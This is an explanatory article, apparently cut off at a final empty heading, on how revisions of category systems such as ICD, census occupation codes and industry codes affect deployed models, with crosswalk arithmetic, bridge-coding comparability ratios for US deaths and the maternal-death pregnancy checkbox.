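# Revisions of category systems under deployed models

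## What a revision does to a model

A category system is a set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. Hospitals use one to record diagnoses, statistical offices use others to classify industries and occupations, and chatbot safety filters sort messages into lists of hazards. Many machine-learning models depend on such systems. Some predict the categories, in which case engineers often call the system a label ontology. Others take the categories as inputs. Monitoring software also counts the cases in each category each month.

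The bodies that own these systems revise them. A revision is a change to the categories or to the rules for assigning cases to them. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose eleventh version, ICD-11, came into effect on 1 January 2022. According to WHO's *ICD11 Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), ICD-11 has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories, and 132 countries are implementing it. WHO also makes smaller changes between major versions. Its *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026) refined clinical content and updated the rule base for coding deaths. The statistical agencies of North America revise their shared industry codes, known as NAICS, every five years. Companies also revise their systems, usually less formally. Amazon has rewritten the guidelines its annotators use to judge whether a product fits a customer's search.

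Sometimes a category list is revised because the world has changed. *Updated unified category system for 1960-2000 Census occupations* (Meyer, 2010) notes that the US census had a category for blacksmiths until 1970 and first had one for computer scientists that year. In other cases, the list's users need something new from it. Developers of self-driving cars who expand to another city may want "school bus" as a separate class. Amazon changed its guidelines after observing what customers did, and agreement among its annotators then rose from about 88% to about 92%.

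A revision changes which answer counts as correct for a patient, worker or street, or which code a record uses to describe them, without changing the patient, worker or street itself. A frozen model, which engineers trained under the old version and have not updated since, still works as it did before the revision.

### Four kinds of change

In a split, one category becomes several. The 1960 US census put lawyers and judges into a single occupation; from 1970 they were two.

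A merge combines several categories into one. According to *Take Action*, a U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce campaign page, the US government's proposal for the 2027 industry codes would merge 46 industries into broader ones and split two others. Makers of custom architectural millwork would share a code with makers of office furniture. The campaigners oppose the plan partly because it would end separate federal data on the merged industries, which the government uses to determine where it may reserve contracts for women-owned firms.

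A move transfers cases from one category to another. For example, ICD-10 classified stroke as a disease of the circulatory system, while ICD-11 classifies it as a disease of the nervous system, according to the World Stroke Organization's *ICD-11 is now officially in effect*. A monitor that totals the cases in the circulatory chapter would show a drop at the switch even if just as many people had strokes. Such a drop is a surveillance artifact, a change in a monitored count that comes from how people classify or record cases rather than from what happened.

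A redefinition changes the rule for a category but keeps its name. Amazon's annotators give each pair of search and product one of four labels: exact, substitute, complement or irrelevant. An outfit for ages three to four used to be labelled irrelevant to a search for a two-year-old's clothes, but under new guidelines a neighbouring size counts as a substitute. *Tackling Concept Shift in Text Classification using Entailment-style Modeling* (Roychowdhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes this change and the 62,500 pairs that human judges labelled under the new guidelines.

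Real revisions mix these. Mapillary, a collection of street images for training self-driving cars, went from 66 classes to 116 between two versions, with splits and merges in the same step. One split divided the old class "sidewalk" into "sidewalk" and "driveway", which narrowed the meaning of "sidewalk". If a frozen model marks a driveway as "sidewalk", that name is still on the list, so no software will reject it, and the mistake is easier to miss than the errors caused by retired names.

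### The standard shifts in symbols

Machine learning has a vocabulary for data that change after training. Write x for a model's input and y for the right label, and let P₁ be the probability distribution in the training period and P₂ the one in a later period. A review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues in 2012 fixed the usual terms, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) writes out in symbols:

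- Covariate shift: P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x), while P₁(y | x) = P₂(y | x). A car designed for American roads meets different traffic and weather in Britain, but a lorry is still a lorry.
- Label shift, also known as prior probability shift: P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y), while P₁(x | y) = P₂(x | y). Flu becomes more common, and flu patients look as they always did.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: P₁(y | x) ≠ P₂(y | x). The same input can have different right labels at different times. Stricter versions add that P₁(x) = P₂(x).

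The definitions overlap, because label shift can also change P(y | x). Suppose 80% of flu patients cough and 20% of other patients do. If one patient in ten has flu, the chance that a coughing patient has it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. If half the patients have flu, the chance is 80%. The meaning of "flu" is the same in both cases, so a change in P(y | x) is not by itself a sign that somebody has changed a category's definition.

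Papers also use these names inconsistently. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how language models perform on unfamiliar data, uses "label shift" for a change in P(y | x), which most authors call concept shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it for the arrival of a new class. Readers who see "label shift" in a paper about revised categories have to check which kind of change it means.

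### Codes as targets and codes as inputs

The effect of a revision depends on where the categories appear in the model. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) distinguishes two functions of z, which is everything on record about a case. The definition Q assigns the right label, y = Q(z), and π produces the reduced description that the model receives, x = π(z).

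If the revised codes are the model's targets, the owner of the category system has replaced Q. The cases and their descriptions stay exactly as they were, and the right answer changes for every case in the set

{ z : Q_old(z) ≠ Q_new(z) }.

Lamaakal's example is a bank rule that flags transactions above 5,000 units. If the bank lowers the threshold to 3,000, the correct label changes only for transactions between the two amounts. The number of these transactions depends on the data, not on how large the edit to the rule looks. An engineer who compares this month's transactions with last month's will not detect the change, because it affects only the correct labels.

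If the revised codes are inputs, π changes and Q does not. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro (2025) studied hospital records from 2008 to 2019 and models that predict death in hospital. The earlier admissions have ICD-9 codes and the later ones have ICD-10 codes. Death in hospital means the same under both, but the model receives different inputs for two patients with the same illness if one was coded under each version. A code that did not exist during training has no learned weight. If a code or group of codes remains but covers different patients, its weight is wrong, and P(y | x) shifts as well as P(x). Fernández-Narro found both covariate and concept shift, and the years before and after ICD-10 fell into separate clusters even after the codes of both versions were grouped into broad common chapters.

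Some models use the codes as both inputs and targets. If a model predicts a patient's next diagnosis from earlier ones, a single revision leaves it with unfamiliar inputs and outdated targets.

Anyone monitoring the system can see when its input categories are revised, because unfamiliar codes start to appear on a certain day. A revision to the target categories can go unnoticed because the inputs may not change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an extreme example in which everything people called a cat is now called a dog and the reverse, while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect the switch from the pictures alone.

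### A separate kind of shift, or a case of concept shift?

The definition of concept shift seems to fit revised targets without adjustment, because P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. Roychowdhury and colleagues classify Amazon's new guidelines as concept shift, and Lamaakal calls the phenomenon "rule-induced concept shift". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates concept shift with two classes that merge into one. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models age, describes it in a way that covers any redefinition: identical inputs may correspond to different labels at different times.

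Amazon had the same four labels before and after, so the two versions of P(y | x) can be compared directly. After a label is split, the two versions are distributions over different sets of labels, and a direct comparison is no longer possible. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, write the label set with a time index, Yᵗ, and hold the distribution of inputs fixed to study how the set itself changes. A split can still be expressed as a change in P(y | x) by using the union of the old and new label sets, with "judge" given zero probability before the revision and "lawyers and judges" given zero probability after it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* takes roughly this view when it treats a changed set of labels as the extreme end of one continuous scale.

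The union works as bookkeeping but does little for a frozen model, which has no output for "judge" and can't gain one by adjusting its existing outputs. Retired categories cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Human-in-the-loop Handling of Knowledge Drift*, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021) point out that a learner that treats the removal of a category as ordinary drift has difficulty reducing that category's probability to exactly zero. They use "knowledge drift" to mean changes to the categories and the relations between them, which they say includes concept drift and is more complex. They have tested methods for handling it in simulations.

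The other argument for treating revisions as a separate kind of change is that people know when one has been made. Methods for concept drift assume that the cause of a change is hidden, so they watch prediction errors or the statistics of the data and adapt the model once the evidence of a change is strong enough. A revision is a decision that somebody made, usually published and dated, and in many cases issued with a table that translates old categories into new ones. Lamaakal argues that waiting for a run of wrong predictions wastes this information, and that knowing a change has occurred is not enough to identify which stored records now have the wrong label. Those records can be identified by comparing the old and new definitions, if both are precise enough for a computer to execute. On Lamaakal's benchmark, a method that started from the known change reprocessed 14.7% of the stored records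 and took 179 seconds per update, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining. These results show that the extra information is useful, but the figures come from a benchmark of explicit rules and would not carry over to a classification whose rules need human judgement.

In practice, a revision may not take effect on a single date. The Census Bureau expects most of its economic programs to have adopted the 2022 industry codes by the end of 2027, followed by its survey of vehicles in 2028 and its survey of freight shipments in 2030. A model that draws on several of these sources will receive data coded under both versions for years. A team that buys coded data from a supplier may first notice a revision as a change in its own error rates, which will look like ordinary drift until the team finds the cause.

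Mathematically, a revision of targets is a case of concept shift, as long as labels can have probability zero. Concept shift describes the damage to the model well but is a poor guide to repairing it. A detector built for hidden change may still catch a revision, but a team that relies on it alone fails to use the known date, the list of affected categories and, often, a translation table.

### The crosswalk as a matrix

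The translation table is called a crosswalk, or a correspondence table. It lists, for each old category, the new categories to which it can correspond. An old code with a single possible successor is a one-to-one code; an old code with several is a one-to-many code. In its plain form the table holds links and no proportions. With proportions it becomes a matrix T, with a row for every old category j and a column for every new category k:

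T_jk = P(new k | old j).

Each row sums to one, since every case has to go somewhere.

The best way to estimate T is dual coding, in which coders assign both an old and a new category to the same cases. The US Census Bureau did this after it overhauled its occupation codes, and to a lesser extent its industry codes, between 1970 and 1980. As Weidman (1989), in *Industry and Occupation Imputation*, reports, staff took 127,125 records from the 1970 census and coded them a second time under the 1980 system. The sample contained 202 usable records from the old industry "libraries". Of these, 189 went to one new industry and 8, 3 and 2 to three others, so that row of T is about 0.94, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. (Mortality statisticians summarise the same kind of exercise as a comparability ratio, the number of deaths in a category under the new version divided by the number under the old.)

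Given T, translating a table of counts takes one multiplication. If n_old is the column of old counts, then

n_new = Tᵀ n_old,

and the total stays the same. Huang (2024), in *Crossmaps*, works out this arithmetic and warns against mistaking it for data cleaning. The result is an imputation, an estimate of what coders would have recorded under the other system, and it is only as good as the weights. These are sometimes little more than a guess. Romania in 1990 reported two industries under one combined code, and the script behind a published dataset simply gave half of the output to each. Some software does less than that: Huang mentions a package which by default returns the first matching code. WHO attaches a caution of its own to the tables for ICD-11, which "support exchange" but "do not redefine meaning".

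It is tempting to do the same with a frozen model. The model gives P(old j | x) for a new case, T converts old categories to new ones, and multiplying them would seem to give P(new k | x) without any retraining. To see when this works, start from the fact that each case has exactly one old category. The chance that a case with input x is in old category j and new category k is P(old j | x) times P(new k | old j, x). Adding up over the old categories gives an exact relation:

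P(new k | x) = Σⱼ P(old j | x) · P(new k | old j, x).

The shortcut replaces the last factor, P(new k | old j, x), with T_jk, which is P(new k | old j). The two are equal if the new label is conditionally independent of the input x given the old label. Otherwise, the shortcut is valid only where errors happen to cancel.

The condition always holds for a one-to-one code, because every case in the old category goes to the same new one and T_jk is 1 whatever the value of x. Renamings, complete merges and moves of whole categories are therefore safe. The condition nearly always fails for a split, because whoever split the category used some fact about the cases to do it, and x usually contains that fact or something correlated with it.

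Lawyers and judges illustrate the failure. Meyer's census samples from 1970, 1980 and 1990 contain 15,255 lawyers and 752 judges, so T gives anyone from the old joint category a 4.7% chance of being a judge. That figure is correct for the category as a whole but wrong for both the private and public sectors, because all the judges worked for the government. The correct figure is zero for people in private practice and 28% for the 2,659 lawyers and judges who worked in the public sector.

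Averaged over everyone, the errors disappear. If one weights the exact relation by P(x) and adds up over all inputs, the dependence on x averages out and what remains is

P(new k) = Σⱼ P(old j) · T_jk.

T can therefore correct totals if the old totals are right or the model's errors cancel out, but only for the population from which the analysts estimated T. Applying the same 4.7% to the public-sector group alone predicts 125 judges, but the samples contain 752. A hospital makes the same mistake when it applies a national crosswalk to patients who differ from the national population.

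The remedy is to estimate the full factor, P(new k | old j, x), and the Census Bureau was doing so in the 1980s. Weidman describes logistic regressions, fitted to the dual-coded records, that estimate the probability of each new code given the old code and a person's characteristics. Of the old industries, 34 had a single successor and needed no model, while 180 needed one. The bureau then drew five possible new codes, instead of one, for each person in its public files so that researchers could see how much their results depended on the imputation.

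Even with x in the formula, a model can get the totals right while misclassifying individuals. Meyer also tried to identify the actuaries in the 1960 census, which had counted them together with statisticians. Meyer fitted a regression to the later censuses, using industry, income, education and a few other traits, and set the cut-off so that as many actuaries as statisticians were misclassified. The regression classified 88% of people in those censuses correctly. Assuming 80% accuracy for 1960, Meyer estimated that of the 30 people labelled actuaries, 24 were actuaries and 6 were statisticians, while another 6 actuaries were labelled statisticians. The total of 30 would be correct, but 12 people would have the wrong occupation.

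Meyer made the opposite choice for the judges. The regression reassigned 82 of the 2,053 people in the 1960 category, and Meyer thought the true number was probably slightly higher. Reassigning more would have brought the total closer to the best guess but produced more wrong labels than it removed. The task was difficult partly because the human coders had seen each person's job title and a description of the work, and neither was in the data.

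### A thousand records

Suppose there are 1,000 records, 600 in category A and 400 in category B. A frozen model classifies 90% of the records in every group correctly, including any group that a revision later picks out. Before the revision, it gets 900 right.

Suppose a revision moves 150 records from A to B. The model is still right on 765 of the 850 records that don't move. It labels 135 of the moved records A, which was right before the revision and is now wrong. It labels the other 15 B, which was wrong and is now right. The total is 780 correct answers, so measured accuracy falls from 90% to 78%.

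Suppose instead that 150 records move from A to B and another 150 from B to A. The model is right on 630 of the 700 that stay and on 30 of the 300 that move. Accuracy falls to 66%, even though A still has 600 records and B still has 400.

| | Truly A | Truly B | Model outputs A | Model outputs B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 600 | 400 | 580 | 420 | 90% |
| 150 move from A to B | 450 | 550 | 580 | 420 | 78% |
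| 150 move each way | 600 | 400 | 580 | 420 | 66% |

The model's inputs are the same in all three rows, so its outputs are too, and a dashboard that plots them would show a flat line. Comparing the outputs with newly coded totals would reveal the one-way move, where the model assigns A to 580 records but only 450 now belong there. It would miss the exchange, which adds twice as many errors. Detecting the exchange requires comparing individual records under the new rules.

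With two categories, a revision lowers overall accuracy by m(2a − 1), where m is the share of records that change category and a is the model's accuracy on those records before the revision. For the one-way move, that is 0.15 × 0.8, or 12 points. This is a high estimate of the loss because 90% is a high estimate of a. The records that change category are often near a boundary, where a model tends to be less confident. If the model was right on only half of them before, the revision would not change its measured accuracy. With more than two categories, the loss can be a little larger, because a prediction that was wrong before the revision may still be wrong after it.

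The crosswalk for the one-way move has T = 0.75 from A to A, 0.25 from A to B, and 1 from B to B. Applied to the true old totals, it gives the correct new totals of 450 and 550. Applied to the model's outputs, it gives 435 and 565, which are slightly off because of the model's own errors. The crosswalk does not help with single records, because the most likely new category for an A is still A. A rule that picks the most likely category therefore changes no predictions and leaves accuracy at 78%. Changing a random quarter of the model's A outputs to B would force the totals to fit, but it would lower accuracy to about 72%, because most of the A outputs were right. If the records contain the fact that decides the move, as a bank's records contain the amount of each transaction, it is possible to relabel exactly the outputs that meet the new rule. This recovers the 135 lost cases and raises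 accuracy to at least 91.5%, slightly better than before the revision.

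## US deaths coded twice for the 1999 change of disease classification

Mortality statisticians call dual coding "bridge coding". US statisticians have published bridge-coding studies since at least the fifth version of the ICD, in use there from 1939 to 1948. For the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, which applied to US deaths from 1999, they recoded most of a year's deaths and traced the large shifts to particular rules. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) reports the preliminary results. US hospital coding did not switch to ICD-10 until 2015, according to the federal advisory committee NCVHS (2023).

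### How coders choose one cause

A death certificate can list several conditions, but the standard tables count each death once, under its underlying cause, as an international conference agreed in 1948. WHO's *Cause of death* defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that started the sequence of events ending in death, or the accident or violence that caused the fatal injury.

In Part I of the death certificate, the doctor writes the chain of events that led to death, with the final condition on line (a) and its causes on the lines below. Part II is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain. If the doctor fills in the form correctly, the underlying cause is on the lowest line used in Part I. Coders accept that condition unless it is highly unlikely to have caused everything above it.

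However, doctors often make mistakes, such as writing the chain in reverse or giving an uninformative cause like cardiac arrest. WHO therefore has further rules for choosing a tentative cause and then modifying it based on the other conditions on the certificate. A change to these rules can move deaths between categories even if every condition keeps the same code.

### What changed in ICD-10

ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories for causes of death, compared with about 5,000 in ICD-9. The single code for a heart attack became six, while three codes for essential hypertension became one. Transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply) moved from circulatory diseases to diseases of the nervous system.

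The largest effect on pneumonia came from a selection rule, Rule 3. If the condition a coder has selected is obviously a direct consequence of another condition on the certificate, the coder selects that other condition instead. ICD-9 had this rule too, but ICD-10 greatly extended the list of conditions that can cause pneumonia.

Suppose a person is injured in an accident and dies of pneumonia two months later. The doctor writes pneumonia in Part I of the death certificate and the injury in Part II. An ICD-9 coder would choose pneumonia, because ICD-9 counted the injury as the cause of the pneumonia only if it happened less than four weeks before death. An ICD-10 coder with the same certificate and the same definition of pneumonia would choose the accident.

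Anderson and colleagues compared the two versions of the classification on the same deaths and found that the number due to pneumonia fell from 71,804 under the old version to 49,954 under the new one. The new version assigned most of the difference to heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease and other conditions that can lead to pneumonia. Influenza has its own codes, and its count barely changed, from 567 deaths to 572.

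A crosswalk that only matched the names of codes would miss this change, because it would link the ICD-9 pneumonia codes to the ICD-10 ones and leave all 71,804 deaths under pneumonia. Translating a code with a one-to-one match is therefore safe only if the rules for choosing that code have also stayed the same. Dual coding captures changes in both the codes and the rules because each death is coded again from its certificate.

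### Recoding the deaths of 1996

The deaths of 1996 already had ICD-9 codes. To add ICD-10 codes, staff at the National Center for Health Statistics, the federal agency responsible for US death statistics, ran the records through two programs. The first, MICAR, coded each condition on the death certificate. The second, ACME, applied the selection rules to these codes to select the underlying cause. The resulting sample contained 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%.

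The programs rejected more than 450,000 records, and staff had time to code only 13,703 of them by hand before the report came out. The rejected records included a disproportionate number of rare causes, maternal deaths and complications of surgery, as well as certificates with wording that the software did not recognise.

The team also left out about 40,000 records whose certificates arrived with a cause that was still under investigation or later proved wrong. Staff had corrected the ICD-9 codes for these deaths but not the text that went into the new software, so comparing the two sets of codes would have shown changes unrelated to ICD-10.

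The agency was also replacing its 72-cause list for published tables with a list of 113 causes. The new list, for example, separated accidents from adverse effects of medical care, which the old list had combined. The team matched ICD-9 codes to the new list and used that list for both counts so that the comparison would not mix a change in grouping with a change in coding.

### The comparability ratio

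In symbols, the comparability ratio for cause i is

C_i = D_i,ICD-10 / D_i,ICD-9,

where both counts come from the same set of deaths. Septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, had 17,791 deaths under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10. Its ratio is 21,258 / 17,791 = 1.1949, an increase of about 19%. Much of this came from Rule 3, because ICD-10 coders choose septicemia over pneumonia when a certificate lists both. ICD-10 also moved septic shock into the category from a chapter of ill-defined conditions.

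Viral hepatitis deaths fell from 1,346 to 1,123, a ratio of 0.8343. ICD-10 treats viral hepatitis as a direct consequence of HIV, so coders choose HIV when both are on the certificate. Part of the fall came from a mistake in MICAR's decision tables, which sent some deaths to a category for the after-effects of hepatitis. Software errors were also the main reason for the ratio of 0.9144 for bacterial sepsis in newborns, and Anderson and colleagues expected ICD-10 to increase that category once programmers had fixed them.

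| Cause of death | ICD-9 | ICD-10 | Ratio | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | Less definite diagnoses now count |
| Septicemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 | Rule 3; septic shock moved in |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.0000 | No net change |
| Viral hepatitis | 1,346 | 1,123 | 0.8343 | Now a consequence of HIV; software errors |
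| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 | Rule 3 |

Alzheimer's disease has the highest ratio in the table because ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis. If a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", coders assigned the death to presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's is enough. About 95% of the increase in deaths coded as Alzheimer's came from deaths previously coded as presenile dementia.

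The recoding also changed the list of leading causes of death for 1996. Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten in eighth place, chronic liver disease dropped out, and diabetes overtook influenza and pneumonia.

The final ratios were close to the preliminary ones for the two causes with the largest changes. CDC's *Comparability ratio* (updated September 2026) gives 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia.

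### Comparing 1998 with 1999

To compare a year coded in ICD-9 with one coded in ICD-10, statisticians multiply the earlier figure by the ratio:

adjusted 1998 figure = 1998 figure × C_i.

The United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and, in preliminary data, 63,686 in 1999. Adjusted for the change of classification, the 1998 figure is 91,871 × 0.6982, or about 64,144, so deaths fell by 0.7%. Without the adjustment, the fall would be 30.7%.

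The same method works for death rates. The age-standardised rate for 1998 was 34.6 deaths per 100,000 people, or 24.2 after adjusting for the change of classification. The 1999 rate was 23.5. The adjustment reduces the apparent fall from 32.1% to 2.9%, so nearly all of it was due to the change of classification.

### When the ratio misleads

A ratio measures only the net change in a category. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both versions, but these were not necessarily the same deaths. ICD-10 changed the rules for deciding which of several cancers came first, and nearly every specific type of cancer gained some deaths and lost others.

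The published standard error allows a rough estimate of how many deaths were exchanged. For a ratio of exactly 1, the usual formula gives

standard error ≈ √(deaths in + deaths out) / old count.

The standard error of the ratio for kidney cancer is 0.0022, so the deaths that moved into or out of the category total about (0.0022 × 9,521)², or 440, roughly 220 in each direction. A frozen model that reproduced the ICD-9 codes perfectly would now be wrong about all 440. The ratio does not show these flows, but the full crosswalk matrix would.

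Another weakness is that the sample left out the records the software rejected. Anderson and colleagues argued that this was unlikely to cause serious bias, because a death from heart disease, for example, should be about as likely to stay in its category whether or not the software accepted the record. This is plausible for common diseases, but less so when the software rejected the record because of the cause of death. The team did not publish ratios for causes that the sample clearly represented poorly.

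The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* uses national ratios from December 2000, including 0.89 for accidental poisoning. Anderson and colleagues withheld that ratio five months later, and CDC now gives a final ratio of 1.04 for unintentional poisoning. Analysts who used the first ratio would have expected ICD-10 to reduce the count of these deaths by 11%, but the final ratio implies a 4% increase.

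Ratios can also go out of date. Between 1996 and 1998, US deaths coded as Alzheimer's disease rose from 21,397 to 22,725, while deaths coded as presenile dementia rose much faster, from 11,877 to 15,672. ICD-10 counts nearly all of the presenile dementia deaths as Alzheimer's disease. With the 1998 figures, the ratio would be about (22,725 + 15,672) / 22,725, or 1.69, and Anderson and colleagues thought it could reach 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. Neither set of rules changed, but doctors were describing more deaths in the terms that the two sets treated differently.

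Wisconsin had 513 deaths from Alzheimer's disease in 1998. Multiplying by the 1996 national ratio gives 797, but the actual number in 1999 was 1,169, so even the adjusted figures show a rise of 47% in one year. A ratio of 1.9 would raise the 1998 figure to only 975. Wisconsin's doctors may have worded certificates differently from doctors elsewhere, or more people may have died of the disease. The totals alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The national ratio worked well for septicemia, raising the state's 1998 figure from 317 deaths to 379, compared with an actual 376 in 1999.

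Deaths in motor vehicle accidents went wrong for a different reason. ICD-10 required the certificate to make clear that a motor vehicle was involved, which gave a ratio of 0.8527. US officials then decided that an accident on a road or highway was enough, and the ratio rose to 0.9754. Wisconsin's table still has the old ratio, which reduces the 753 deaths of 1998 to 642. Compared with the 761 deaths of 1999, this suggests a rise of 19%. With the newer ratio, the rise is about 4%. (This assumes that Wisconsin's 1999 data follow the US decision, which seems likely because the state recorded few deaths in the category that would otherwise have received them.)

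The CDC warns that the ratios may not be appropriate for particular age groups, races or sexes. In principle, coders apply the same rules to nearly everyone, but groups differ in their causes of death and in which conditions appear together on their death certificates. A national ratio averages over these differences, as does a national crosswalk.

*Cause-specific mortality time series analysis*, a paper on sudden changes in death statistics, reports that Scotland, Sweden, Italy, Spain, France and Canada did bridge coding for the move to ICD-10. As far as the authors knew, most European countries did not. They thought one country probably could not use another's ratios, because reporting practices and interpretations of the ICD vary between countries.

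A country may need bridge coding even without a new version of the ICD. The Office for National Statistics' *Results of the ICD-10 v2010 bridge coding study, England and Wales, 2009* measured the effect of a software update within ICD-10. The notes to Statistics Netherlands' *Deaths; underlying cause of death (shortlist), sex, age* describe a considerable shift in the Dutch figures in 2013, when the office introduced automatic coding. The office also began applying the yearly ICD-10 updates that year, so the software may not explain all of the shift.

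### The move to ICD-11

Countries are starting to code deaths in ICD-11, but at very different speeds. WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018, but according to its *ICD-11 Implementation*, countries may use ICD-10 for as long as necessary, without penalty. The 132 countries that WHO counts as implementing ICD-11 are at various stages, and the count does not show how many use it for deaths. WHO reported in May 2026 that its online coding service had processed 70,000 death certificates in three months. That is small compared with the 2.3 million deaths in the United States in 1996 alone, although countries can also use ICD-11 offline.

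Toelsie's *Digital transformation of mortality reporting using an ICD-11 integrated death certificate system* describes how Suriname's health ministry replaced a paper death certificate from 1958 with a digital one in which doctors select ICD-11 diagnoses directly. Other countries are still training staff. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) reported that professionals from 18 countries, including the United States, Brazil and Mexico, took a course on coding deaths in ICD-11 between April and July 2026. The course covered comparability studies, and PAHO's *Transition to ICD-11* recommends dual coding during the switch.

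Early studies have tested whether existing records contain enough information for ICD-11. In Germany, *Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate with the 11th Revision* found that more than 80% of the coding results were appropriate. However, 45.7% of the main codes were for conditions "not otherwise specified", probably because the doctors had not written down the details that ICD-11 can record. The study tested coding quality and does not provide ratios for adjusting a trend.

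A Canadian study, *Applying an ICD-10 to ICD-11 mapping tool to identify causes of death*, used WHO's translation tables to convert the codes for a sample of Alberta deaths to ICD-11. Using the tables takes much less work than coding the certificates again, but it would miss a change like the one that affected pneumonia in 1999. WHO recommends the tables for comparing data and advises against using them to convert records automatically.

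The largest published differences come from Lebanon. Harb, Sinno and colleagues (2026), in *Transitioning health data systems from International Classification of Diseases 10*, analysed 21,938 hospital deaths from 2022 under both ICD-10 and ICD-11. Switching from ICD-10 to ICD-11 lowered the share of deaths from cardiovascular disease from 33.2% to 14.7% and the share from cancer from 13.2% to 8.0%. The share classified as ill-defined diseases rose from 12.7% to 33.5%.

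Much of the fall in cardiovascular deaths seems to come from cardiac arrest moving to a different chapter. ICD-10 places it among the circulatory diseases, while ICD-11 places it among symptoms and signs. About 3,500 of the Lebanese hospital deaths were coded as unspecified cardiac arrest under ICD-10, and the cardiovascular total fell by 4,054. The share of deaths with vague causes, counted across all chapters, rose only from 44.4% to 47.4%.

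The move does not account for the fall in cancer, which Harb and colleagues could not fully explain. They chose the underlying cause with one program, Iris, for ICD-10 and another, WHO's DORIS, for ICD-11. They also gave DORIS the descriptions of the ICD-10 codes instead of having coders reread the original certificates. A third program, which sorted the results into disease groups, rejected many of the detailed ICD-11 codes for diabetes with complications. Diabetes deaths numbered 414 under ICD-10, 379 with basic ICD-11 codes and 90 with detailed ones.

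The comparability ratio would be 0.22 (90 divided by 414), but using it to adjust Lebanon's diabetes trend would introduce a software error into the statistics. Harb and colleagues recommend using the same program for both versions and having an experienced coder supervise the automatic selection.

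## Maternal deaths and COVID-19 cases: the name stays and the counting rule changes

US death statistics changed again from 2003, this time without a new version of the ICD. States began adding a question about pregnancy to their death certificates, and the reported rate of maternal deaths more than doubled. During the first wave of the epidemic in early 2020, China's health authorities rewrote the definition of a COVID-19 case several times in seven weeks. In both cases the category kept its name while the rule for counting changed, so a crosswalk of category names would miss the change.

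### The pregnancy checkbox

WHO defines a maternal death as the death of a woman during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a cause that the pregnancy or its management brought on or made worse. Accidental and incidental causes do not count. Doctors often wrote the disease on the death certificate but not the pregnancy. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) cites earlier studies in which as many as half of all maternal deaths could not be identified from the stated causes.

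The 2003 version of the standard certificate therefore added checkboxes asking whether a woman was pregnant when she died, within the previous 42 days or within the previous year. Our World in Data's *The rise in reported maternal mortality rates in the US* (2024) explains that the coding system counted a death as maternal, whatever else the certificate said, if the woman was aged 10 to 54, had died of a medical condition and was marked as pregnant at death or in the previous 42 days. A single mistaken tick could put a 50-year-old who died of cancer in this category. WHO's definition had not changed, but coders now accepted different evidence that a death met it.

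Four states had the new question in 2003, and the last adopted it in 2017. The rate rose steadily over that period. *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends* (Rossen, Womack and colleagues, 2020) gives 9.9 deaths per 100,000 live births for 1999 and 21.6 for 2017. NCHS stopped producing a national rate in 2008 because of concerns about the data, and researchers and journalists calculated their own rates from the same records until it resumed in 2018.

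### A few wrong ticks among many deaths

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that 400 women die of maternal causes in a year and 100,000 women die of other causes. Doctors tick the box correctly for all 400, and tick it by mistake for 0.5% of the others. The mistakes add 500 deaths, so the count is 900. More than half of the deaths counted as maternal were misclassified, even though doctors filled in 99.5% of the boxes correctly.

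In symbols, the count is

D = s·M + f·N,

where M is the number of true maternal deaths, s the share of them that the certificates identify, N the number of other deaths and f the rate of wrong ticks. When N is 250 times as large as M, even a very small f can dominate the total.

The same rate of mistakes also does more damage among older women, who die more often and are less often pregnant:

| Invented example | True maternal deaths | Other deaths | Wrong ticks (0.5%) | Count | Count / true |
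|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 300 | 30,000 | 150 | 450 | 1.5 |
| 40 and over | 100 | 70,000 | 350 | 450 | 4.5 |

Rossen and colleagues estimate from the real data that the checkbox raised the rate by 4 to 14 deaths per 100,000 births in the age groups from 15 to 39, and by 145 among women aged 40 and over.

The true rate of wrong ticks is uncertain. Rossen and colleagues checked the death certificates of girls under 10 and women of 55 and over, for whom pregnancy is implausible. In most states, fewer than 0.05% of these had a tick for pregnancy, and the highest share was 0.34%, in North Dakota. Mistakes may be more common for women of childbearing age, because a wrong tick looks less odd, so the team tested assumed rates of 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%. The medical director of Louisiana's review committee told NPR that the committee very commonly finds the box ticked for a 70-year-old man.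 Louisiana had one of the largest jumps in its maternal death rate after adopting the box.

### Counting the same deaths without the box

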